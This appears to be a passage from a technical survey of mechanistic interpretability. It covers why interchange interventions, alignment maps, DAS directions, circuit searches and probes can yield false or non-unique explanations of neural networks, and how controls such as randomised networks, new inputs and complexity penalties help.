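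With non-linear maps applied to the middle layer, IIA was nearly perfect for all four models before training, when their weights were random. After training, IIA was lower for the two smaller models, possibly because their activations had become too similar to one another. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an 8-layer map matched it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every step tested. The linear map came close to a perfect score only at the end of training.

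Such tests are easier to judge when the network's algorithm is known. In a third task, the network receives three pairs of objects and must determine whether the objects match in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. It could compute "(first AND middle) OR (middle AND last)" or "middle AND (first OR last)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's variables there. Linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the algorithm each network had learned, and about 75% and 65% for the other algorithm. Non-linear maps gave an almost perfect IIA for both algorithms in both networks, so they couldn't identify which algorithm each network had learned.

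### What a linear map assumes

Each kind of map fits a different hypothesis about how networks store information. The privileged bases hypothesis holds that neurons are the natural units, so a variable has its own group of neurons and the identity map is enough. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store variables in linear subspaces, which don't have to align with neurons but can be isolated by a rotation. The non-linear representation hypothesis allows any encoding.

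Some networks do use non-linear encodings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks encode each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude. For example, a symbol in the first and third positions might contribute 1 and 0.01 along the same direction, for a total of 1.01. A rotation can't put the two contributions in separate coordinates, because they lie on one line.

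The evidence from large language models is less clear. Engels and colleagues found that these models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such features linear but multi-dimensional, and say they know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Both descriptions are reasonable. A linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and swapping the activations in that whole plane replaces one day with another, but no linear coordinate gives the angle that distinguishes the days.

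This leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A low score with linear maps may mean that the network lacks the variable or only that it stores the variable in some other way, while a high score with unrestricted maps is not evidence that the network has the variable. For example, as ordinary networks trained on their task with three pairs, linear IIA for the first algorithm rose in the last two layers and then fell, while non-linear IIA stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the networks may have moved from a linear to a non-linear encoding. But the networks may instead have stopped using those variables, and we can't determine which happened from either score.

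### Earlier versions of the problem

Researchers had a similar argument about how powerful a probe should be. If a layer keeps all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, even if the network doesn't use it. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed controlling for a probe's ability to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and Voita and Titov measured how short a description of the labels could be with the probe's help. According to Sutter and colleagues, the dispute was never settled.

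Interventions can have this difficulty too, even though changing a network's behaviour in a predicted way takes more than finding information in it. A flexible alignment map can compute the variable's value from the activations, as a probe does, and then produce new activations that lead to the required answer.

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised this problem earlier in philosophy. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any object implements almost any computation. Suppose a rock passes through four states as it warms up, and a program alternates between "on" and "off". If we label the rock's first and third states "on" and the other two "off", the rock goes through the same steps as the program.

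David Chalmers replied that implementation needs a stricter mapping, because the labels cover only what the rock did and not what it would have done from another starting state. He also required the computation's state to have several components, each realised by its own part of the system, with the right causal relations between the parts. These requirements rule out the rock, but a network with a suitable alignment map has a separate coordinate for each variable, and every interchange intervention has the predicted result. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than earlier ones.

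### Which interventions show that a network implements an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system implements an algorithm if we can translate the system's variables into new ones and then group those into the algorithm's variables. The translation must come from a permitted class of functions, such as the linear functions, but their definition does not specify which class. The choice of class also determines which operations on the system count as setting one of the algorithm's variables.

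Some of these operations are strange. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. Its variable $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches. $D_2$ uses all four inputs to compute the final answer, which is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and the output copies $D_2$. So $D_1$ has no effect on the output. The usual algorithm for this task has the variables $B_1$ and $B_2$, one for whether each pair matches, and compares them. A simple translation connects the two:

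$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = 1 \text{ if } D_1 = D_2, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

To set $B_1$ to 1 in the circuit, we must fix $D_1$ at 1 and give $D_2$ a new mechanism that checks only whether the second pair matches. The output then changes exactly as the algorithm predicts, but only because we rewired the circuit. Many people would deny that the original circuit compared the pairs the way the algorithm does.

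Geiger, Harding and Icard are nevertheless inclined to say that a system implements an algorithm if any translation works. They follow an interventionist view, on which explaining something means finding out what makes a difference to it and how to control it. The translation provides perfect control over the output, one variable at a time. Ruling it out as unnatural would require a standard other than control. They add that a true claim about implementation may still explain very little.

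This position is consistent, but it makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm a weak one. Under the theorem's assumptions, a network implements every algorithm for its task that fits into it, so identifying which one explains the network's behaviour requires a criterion beyond implementation.

### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The search for a map can then fail, so a success is some evidence that the network uses the algorithm. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used only rotations to search for the carried digit in four-digit addition, in two versions of a language model. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping the supposed carry produced exactly the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across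 Neural Networks* allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, but notes that the alignment between two causal models still isn't unique.

But we need a reason to prefer linear maps, and the theorem by Zaghw and colleagues about blocks of features doesn't provide one. It allows any invertible change within a block, including non-linear ones, but not a rotation that mixes two blocks. It also assumes that the blocks already match concepts, so it can't show whether they do. Linear maps can still produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features*.

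### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that contains a table of answers should fail on inputs that aren't in the table. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, using test names that weren't in the training sentences. The non-linear map failed on the untrained model but still scored 100% on the trained one, where the linear map also did fairly well.

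The paper's discussion reports that the map fails with new names, but doesn't mention that this happened only in the untrained model, as the appendix shows. That makes the result more encouraging, because testing with new names separated a network that had learned the task from one that had not. The competition that Arad and colleagues organised has a similar safeguard for this task, a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

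New inputs are a demanding test only if they differ in a way that would expose a wrong interpretation. In the tasks with pairs of objects, each object was a list of random numbers, so the test objects were also new. Flexible maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks and matched both rival algorithms for the three pairs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard explain why generalisation matters for what a variable represents, as well as for avoiding overfitting. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we explain this by saying that she represents whether the two faces are the same. If she has learned the general algorithm and can tell up from down, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the variable in our explanation represented at most sameness within a narrower range of things.

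Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Huang and colleagues used this idea to predict how language models behave. Variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's performance on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers when it is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect a map to be useful in this way only if it follows how the network works. They also say that Sutter and colleagues' reversible networks couldn't learn the contrived maps that the theorem describes. This is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object, so we can't count on bad maps being hard to learn.

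### Penalising complexity

Another remedy is to prefer simple maps. The map in the small example needed a separate entry for each of its 12 mixed pairs. With $n$ inputs it would need $n(n-1)$ entries, or 999,000 for 1,000 inputs. A map that follows the network's own structure wouldn't have to grow this way, so a penalty for complexity should favour it. The experiments fit this expectation, since simpler and simpler maps became sufficient as the networks learned their tasks.

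Nobody has a principled way to decide how much an additional layer in the map must improve accuracy to justify the added complexity. Complexity is also hard to measure, because even a rotation, which is linear, can have many adjustable parameters. One that selects 512 of the 1,024 dimensions in a layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 512 × 512 = 262,144.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for the task with names, because the linear map's score followed the model's accuracy during training, while the most flexible map scored well throughout. They say they can't justify this intuition formally, and recommend deciding case by case. Their linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the linear map, too, had learned part of the solution.

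## False and competing matches under restricted maps

A match is more informative when only linear maps are allowed, but it can still misdescribe the network, and several incompatible matches can pass the same test.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a single direction can mislead. Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

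$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \quad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Neuron $h_3$ carries the number. Neuron $h_1$ is disconnected because no later step uses it. Neuron $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input but setting it to another value would change the output.

Suppose the base is $x = 1$, the source is $x = 5$, and we swap along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's hidden layer differs from the base's by (4,0,4). The part of this difference along $v$ is (2,2,0), so the swap changes the base's activations from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced $h_3$, even though $h_3$ is still 1. The swap used information about the source from $h_1$ to change $h_2$, which then changed the output, but nothing in the network connects $h_1$ and $h_2$.

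Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and expect it to be common in the MLPs of language models. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later computation. The values along those dimensions can still vary between inputs, as $h_1$ does.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the task in which Bob gives something to Ann and the model must complete the sentence with "Ann". In GPT-2 Small, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the giver is the first or second person named, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name. Earlier research had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which lies between these two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another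 in the residual stream after layer 8. They then measured how much a swap along each direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output. A score of 100% means that the lead is gone on average, and a higher score means that the wrong name is ahead.

| What the swap changes | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
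| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the direction in the MLP eliminated most of its effect, and swapping all the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. A direction with an even stronger effect could still be found after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect in a similar test. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so this test removed the part that the three main name-finding heads don't read.

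Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that such directions reflect how a network represents information. They say a good representation usually has a part that later layers ignore, because nothing stops earlier layers from using those dimensions. They point out that even $h_3$ fails the test in the copying network. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

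This figure depends on whether the remaining part is stretched back to length 1 before swapping along it, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that stretching would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss completely, since the hidden layer becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The halfway direction $v$ also gives 5 after stretching, because its remaining part points the same way. Without stretching, $v$ keeps 40% of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. The test therefore can't single out $h_3$ in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their example, since rotating the hidden layer lets $v$ and $h_3$ exchange roles. They argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

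Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping along a direction in the MLP changed the answer as intended only about 4% of the time, compared with 70% in the residual stream, so they would conclude that DAS had found nothing in the MLP. They add that the measure of preference can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with effects of this size would change the answer.

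Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part isn't by itself reason enough to reject a direction. But the effect in the MLP remained when random numbers replaced the MLP's weights, so the effect is weak evidence that training put the variable there.

Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed the facts the model recalled, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part again eliminated the effects. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so the high-level model it matched was just "return the source's answer". The result may still explain why adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's weights can edit a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are roughly equivalent to interventions on a single direction.

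### Parasite features

A map can produce a false match even without a disconnected direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a more general case, in which a map links two directions that the network does not. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two classes, such as sentences about men and sentences about women. Moving the activations along a steering direction changes the output, for example by making the next verb plural. If the network doesn't use the discriminative direction to control the steering direction, a map that links them has found a parasite feature.

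One thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and adds a neuron with no outgoing weights. The neuron is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The new model behaves like the old one on every input, but a linear map can make it look as if the subject's gender controlled the number of the verb.

For a swap of one variable, any linear map gives

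$$h' = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\, w, \qquad \langle r, w\rangle = 1.$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product. The swap measures the difference between source and base along $r$ and then moves the activations along $w$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction, but they can differ in other linear maps.

In this example, let $g$ be the gender neuron and $n$ the model's direction for number, where negative values produce singular verbs and positive values produce plural ones. "The man" gives $(g,n) = (-1,-1)$ and "the woman" gives $(1,-1)$. With "the man" as the base, "the woman" as the source, $r = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$, the swap adds $2 \times (1,1)$ to the base and produces $(1,1)$, so the verb becomes plural. A rotation that uses the direction halfway between $g$ and $n$ reaches only $(0,0)$, the border between singular and plural. If the neuron's values were $-3$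 and $+3$ instead, the same rotation would reach $(0,2)$ and also make the verb plural.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the classes are far enough apart and each class is compact enough. Suppose the discriminative value is above $\delta_d$ for one class and below $-\delta_d$ for the other, and the steering value determines the output once it passes $\delta_s$ or $-\delta_s$. Let $m$ be how far a swap moves the activations in the steering direction for each unit of difference in the discriminative direction. Swaps between classes must move them far enough to change the output, and swaps within a class must not change it:

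$$2\delta_d\, m > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_s, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{spread}}\, m < \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest steering value, positive or negative, that any input produces. $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest discriminative difference within a class, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between any input's steering value and a threshold. Some value of $m$ satisfies both conditions if

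$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_s}{2\delta_d}.$$

This inequality doesn't depend on whether the network connects the two directions. A rotation restricts the choice of $m$, so the theorem for rotations has stricter conditions, including $\delta_d > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_s$.

### Gender, verbs and addition

Sutter and colleagues looked for false matches in real language models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation vector and then applies an invertible linear function to the first two coordinates. A swap replaces one of those two coordinates.

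In the first, nonsensical task, masculine subjects should take "is" and feminine ones "are", although every subject was singular. The researchers trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 others. In Pythia-1B, the more flexible maps had strong effects in many layers, while the effects of rotations were weaker and less consistent. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds did about equally well, with factors of about 12 and 13, possibly because rotations also find parasites in that model.

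The match is harmless because nobody would propose that algorithm. The second task was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations had given only weak evidence of a variable for the carried 1. After training on 34,400 pairs, the more flexible maps reliably changed the answer by 10 on new pairs when exactly one of the source and base required a carry. By the usual standard, Sutter and colleagues had found the carry variable.

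As a control, they kept the same difference between inputs with and without a carry, but trained maps to change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version reached at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7, so success with 10 is little evidence that the model uses a carry variable in this subspace.

The geometry also looks wrong. Sutter and colleagues moved test inputs to points across the plane of the two special coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. The nonsensical verb task showed the same pattern. When they instead trained a map for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

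Removing the plane from the model's activations reduced its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. This removal test is weaker evidence than the control with other numbers, because later components can compensate for a removal, as in the Hydra effect. Sutter and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the model represents the carry non-linearly somewhere else.

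Another experiment used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", each followed by a question about its sentiment. The maps learned to change the answer using whether the subject was food or entertainment, instead of using the adjectives. On sentences with new words, a swap made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the alternative. Swaps between two subjects of the same kind were not neutral, because the researchers had trained those swaps, too, to favour one answer.

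The illusions that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case of parasite features. In general, the network may use the discriminative direction for other purposes, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, so Wu and colleagues' defence of disconnected dimensions doesn't justify these matches. The requirement that the two directions be "causally independent" is the weak point, because Sutter and colleagues define it only informally. They suggest that directions are independent if they concern unrelated things, like gender and number, or if moving along one doesn't affect what the other does. The first condition is easy to judge for a nonsensical task, but a carry and a change of 10 in the answer are related, so judging that case depends on the controls.

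Matching an algorithm under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful interpretation, even with linear maps. One safeguard that takes little extra work is to repeat the search with an effect that no reasonable algorithm would produce, as Sutter and colleagues did with the numbers from 1 to 9.

### Inputs that never come apart

A match can be misleading even without rotation. Suppose a network has inputs $a$ and $b$, a hidden neuron $c = a$, and output $y = c$. Input $b$ feeds a neuron with no outgoing connections. If we test the network only on (0,0) and (1,1), $a$ and $b$ are always equal.

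The high-level model is a chain in which an input $P$ determines $Q$, and $Q$ determines the output. $Q$ corresponds to $c$, but $P$ corresponds to $b$, the input that has no effect. All the values agree on both inputs and under every intervention on $Q$. For example, on input (0,0), $do(c = 1)$ gives $b = 0$, $c = 1$ and $y = 1$, and the high-level model gives the same values under $do(Q = 1)$. The chain therefore passes the test for a causal abstraction on these inputs, although it wrongly implies that $b$ causes the output. On input (1,0), the chain predicts 0, but the network returns 1.

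The match is acceptable if we only care about the permitted inputs, since the two models can't be told apart there. But people usually study a network's mechanism to predict what it will do on other inputs. If we know that a network adds its inputs, we can predict its answer to a sum we never tested, but someone who relies on this chain will make wrong predictions whenever $a$ and $b$ differ.

A test on some inputs can't guarantee that an explanation holds on the others without further assumptions, because there is always another network that behaves identically on the tested inputs and differently elsewhere. Explanations that hold only in typical cases are still useful if they state their conditions, here $a = b$. Stating this condition would prevent the wrong prediction on (1,0), but it wouldn't correct the mistake about the mechanism, since even on (1,1) the output is 1 because of $a$.

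An intervention on $b$ alone would expose the error, since the output wouldn't change. The match holds only because the test never varies the two inputs separately. In a language model, $a$ and $b$ may correspond to two properties of a text that nearly always occur together, and the researcher may have noticed only one. Li and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, where a subspace seemed to hold the final answer on inputs for which one part of the formula was enough to determine it.

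### Several algorithms for one network

Some competing matches are all correct by the standards of the test. In the exclusive-or network, OR, AND and exclusive-or itself are all linear functions of the two hidden neurons. Any two of them can serve as coordinates for the hidden layer, which gives three high-level models:

| Hidden variables | How the model gets the output |
|---|---|
| OR and AND | Subtracts AND from OR |
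| Exclusive-or and OR | Copies exclusive-or and ignores OR |
| Exclusive-or and AND | Copies exclusive-or and ignores AND |

Each of these models matches the network on all 32 swaps, exactly and under a linear map, but they differ in where the answer is computed. In the first model, the output layer computes it, while in the other two the hidden layer has already computed it.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied this problem in networks that had learned logical functions and were small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. None of the networks had a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible circuits were both faithful and minimal.

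Preferring simple explanations may not be enough to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons* gives an example in which two hidden units copy the input, $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose we judge a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all pass. The smallest are $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, and because the network is symmetrical, we have no reason to prefer either.

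Better interventions solve the problem in this case. When $X$ is 0, setting $A$ to 1 makes the network return 1. The circuit $\{B\}$ fails because it doesn't include $A$ and so predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 eliminates $\{A\}$ in the same way, leaving only $\{A,B\}$. Both are interchange interventions, because they set a unit to the value it has on the other input. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the remaining candidates. More interchange interventions also can't separate the three models of the exclusive-or network if each model uses its own coordinates, since all three already pass every such test.

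Uniqueness and faithfulness are different requirements. Sutter and colleagues point out that an algorithm could match a network in only one way and still do so through a parasite feature. Parasite features also add to the ambiguity by allowing more matches than a faithful method should.

### Comparing interpretations without naming them

Even if a network's interpretation isn't unique, researchers can still ask whether two networks share one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent when every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the paper's method, Congruity, samples them. It changes parts of a network outside the circuit for a task, assuming this preserves the interpretation. It then checks whether the network's activations are closer to those of its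 altered copy or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the altered copy and the other network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the altered copy is always closer, the score is 0.

To test the method on cases with known answers, the researchers wrote six algorithms that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the scores also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

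Earlier studies of the task with names had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although some pairs from different families scored higher for unclear reasons. If such results hold up, a researcher could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. The method doesn't identify the shared interpretation, and for language models it relies on somebody having found the right circuit.

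### Testing explanations against random networks

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

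Many interpretability methods likewise find explanations in networks that have learned nothing. Other researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained features that seemed interpretable. Probes, circuit searches and flexible alignment maps have given similar results. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends applying the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the network, and calculating

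$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{the number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

A small p-value means that the real network's score would be unusual for a randomised one. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tests three probes, comparing each with the same probe on 100 randomised networks. The first predicts whether a film review is positive from BERT's activations. It does much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than on a randomised BERT at any layer. The second predicts parts of speech, and it beats the randomised networks significantly only at BERT's middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

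The third predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Before the first layer, the probe already explains about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduce this to about 38%, while trained layers increase it slightly, and by the last layers the difference is far larger than chance would produce. The comparison supports the modest claim that training added something to the geographical information in the words.

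The choice of randomised network determines which errors the test can catch. Replacing only an MLP's weights was enough to cast doubt on Makelov and colleagues' direction in GPT-2. A completely random network would be a poor control for the parasite in Llama's addition, because it can't add and probably has no direction that changes an answer by exactly 10. The trained model would easily outperform it, so the false match would look significant. *The Dead Salmons* lists other controls, such as shuffled labels and partly trained networks, and stresses that each tests something different.

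The paper also recommends reporting uncertainty, which researchers rarely do for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). An IIA of 66% measured on 1,000 independent swaps has a margin of error of about 3 points from the choice of swaps alone. DAS starts from random directions, so repeating the search may change the result further. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

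### How much circuits vary

The search for circuits is unstable too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by some of the same researchers, first examines the measurement these searches depend on, which is the effect of one component, measured on one input. Even when calculated exactly, this effect varied widely from input to input. Approximating it with faster methods added further noise, as did combining scores from many inputs into one circuit. According to the summary of the 2026 conference version, slight changes to the data or settings changed the circuits dramatically in almost every case.

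The paper's milder figures are for the overlap between pairs of circuits for the same model and task, defined as the share of the connections in either circuit that occur in both. The average overlap was 0.89 for GPT-2 Small on the task with names, and it was lowest, at 0.64, for Llama-3.2-1B on a task about completing a range of years. If two circuits of equal size overlap by 0.64, about 22% of the connections in each are missing from the other.

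The circuits' error in that last case hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 4% of its average, so different sets of connections reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. The paper recommends repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting how stable the circuit is. Resampling would show which connections appear every time, but more data wouldn't help researchers choose between two circuits that would fit any amount of data equally well. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations in such cases.

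## What settles the meaning of a variable

Several explanations can fit the same network equally well, so a hidden variable can pass every available test without having one definite meaning. Before anyone applied causal models to networks, epidemiologists and philosophers knew of a related problem, which is that some quantities everybody understands are surprisingly hard to intervene on.

### Cholesterol, obesity and truthfulness

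The standard example, total cholesterol, comes from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004). Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give it simplified numbers. Let $L$ and $H$ be a person's low-density and high-density cholesterol, each measured from its average, and let $D$ be a score for heart disease:

$$T = L + H, \qquad D = 2L - H + \text{noise}$$

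$L$ and $H$ vary independently and by similar amounts. Raising total cholesterol $T$ by 1 through $L$ makes $D$ rise by 2 on average, while raising it by 1 through $H$ makes $D$ fall by 1. Someone who records only $T$ and $D$ will find that $D$ is 0.5 higher on average when $T$ is 1 higher. A causal model with an arrow from $T$ to $D$ predicts that raising $T$ by 1 will raise $D$ by 0.5, which is correct only if the intervention raises $L$ and $H$ equally. A model with the arrow reversed doesn't give the right predictions either. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, under one reasonable rule about which actions count as interventions, no causal model of $T$ and $D$ alone does.

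Total cholesterol has a clear meaning and doctors measure it routinely, but we can't answer "What happens if we raise it?" until we specify how. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán likewise argued in 2016 that we can't sensibly ask whether obesity causes death without saying how people's weight would change, over what period and by what mechanism. Each way of changing weight gives a different causal question, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to ask.

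Jørgensen and colleagues note that even "having cataract surgery" covers many physical processes, since different doctors operate at different times with slightly different equipment. This vagueness is harmless unless the differences affect the outcome, as they do with cholesterol.

In a 2016 paper, the philosopher James Woodward discussed how to choose variables. Jørgensen and colleagues list several properties a researcher might want, such as that someone can carry out the interventions in the model, that each variable can change on its own, and that the variables keep most of the information in the data. They think the question of which properties to require has been neglected.

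Truthfulness has a familiar meaning, but "make the model more truthful" could refer to training on human ratings, training on a set of written principles, or adding a direction to the activations, and these methods may have different side effects. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss the similar example of honesty and say that researchers have no shared intuition about whether different training methods count as the same intervention. By contrast, setting a neuron to 0 is a single exact operation, even if the neuron means nothing.

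A claim about what a hidden variable means has to describe an exact operation in ordinary words. Suppose a unit $n$ in a language model is +1 after "The parents", which the model continues with "are", and −1 after "The parent", which it continues with "is". Researchers and philosophers disagree about what would justify saying that $n$ means "the subject is plural".

### Human judgement

On one view, causal inference can't justify a researcher's definitions of her variables, because she needs those definitions before she can specify a causal graph, an intervention or an effect. Her choice of variables also limits what she can discover, since she can only test hypotheses about the variables she has defined.

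The statistician David Freedman argued in 1991 that sophisticated statistics cannot replace a close knowledge of where the data came from. His example was John Snow, who investigated cholera in 1854 by going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. For language models, the equivalent would be to check the variables by hand and publish the labelling procedure with the code. A researcher would describe a variable in ordinary words, have a language model judge which texts fit the description, and ask people to check a sample. The wording of the description matters because "helpful" and "helpful without increasing the provider's liability" are different variables. Anyone who disagreed with the labels could inspect a hundred of them and suggest a better description.

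Even for grammatical number, researchers would have to decide how to label some cases. "The team" often takes "are" in British English but usually takes "is" in American English, and "the scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair. Two researchers could disagree about whether $n$ means "the subject is plural" only because they labelled such cases differently.

Research on editing facts shows why people might want to check interventions too, because even precise ones can fail to measure what researchers think they measure. Meng and colleagues (2022) used interventions to locate factual knowledge in particular MLP layers. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the results didn't predict which layers were best to edit, and Wang and Veitch (2025) found that edits at random locations could work as well as edits at a fact's supposed location.

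One objection is that unsupervised learning and nonparametric statistics seem to leave the choice of variables to the data. Defenders of the view reply that somebody still chose the data, the form of the inputs, and constraints such as statistical independence or a measure of distance. Using all available data is also a choice. People check whether these choices were reasonable by looking at the results in cases where they already know the right answer.

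This reply seems right, but it doesn't make the whole claim about $n$ subjective. Once people have decided what counts as a plural subject, it's a matter of fact whether $n$ is positive on the sentences they have labelled plural, and whether changing $n$ changes the verb. On this view, the name would be justified if $n$ matched the published labels, and if people who inspected the effects of changing $n$ agreed that the model now treated the subject as singular or plural. But they might all agree and still be wrong if plural subjects always came with some other property in the sentences they looked at.

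### What the evidence can pin down

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state exactly which quantity a claim is about and which rival claims the evidence doesn't rule out. They sort evidence by the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy: observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Their main example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

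| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
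| For one prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers go beyond their evidence. They found that about half the claims used wording that readers could take to mean more than the evidence supported. That proportion depends partly on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues treated "encodes" as a strong causal claim, but some researchers may use it only to mean that information is present.

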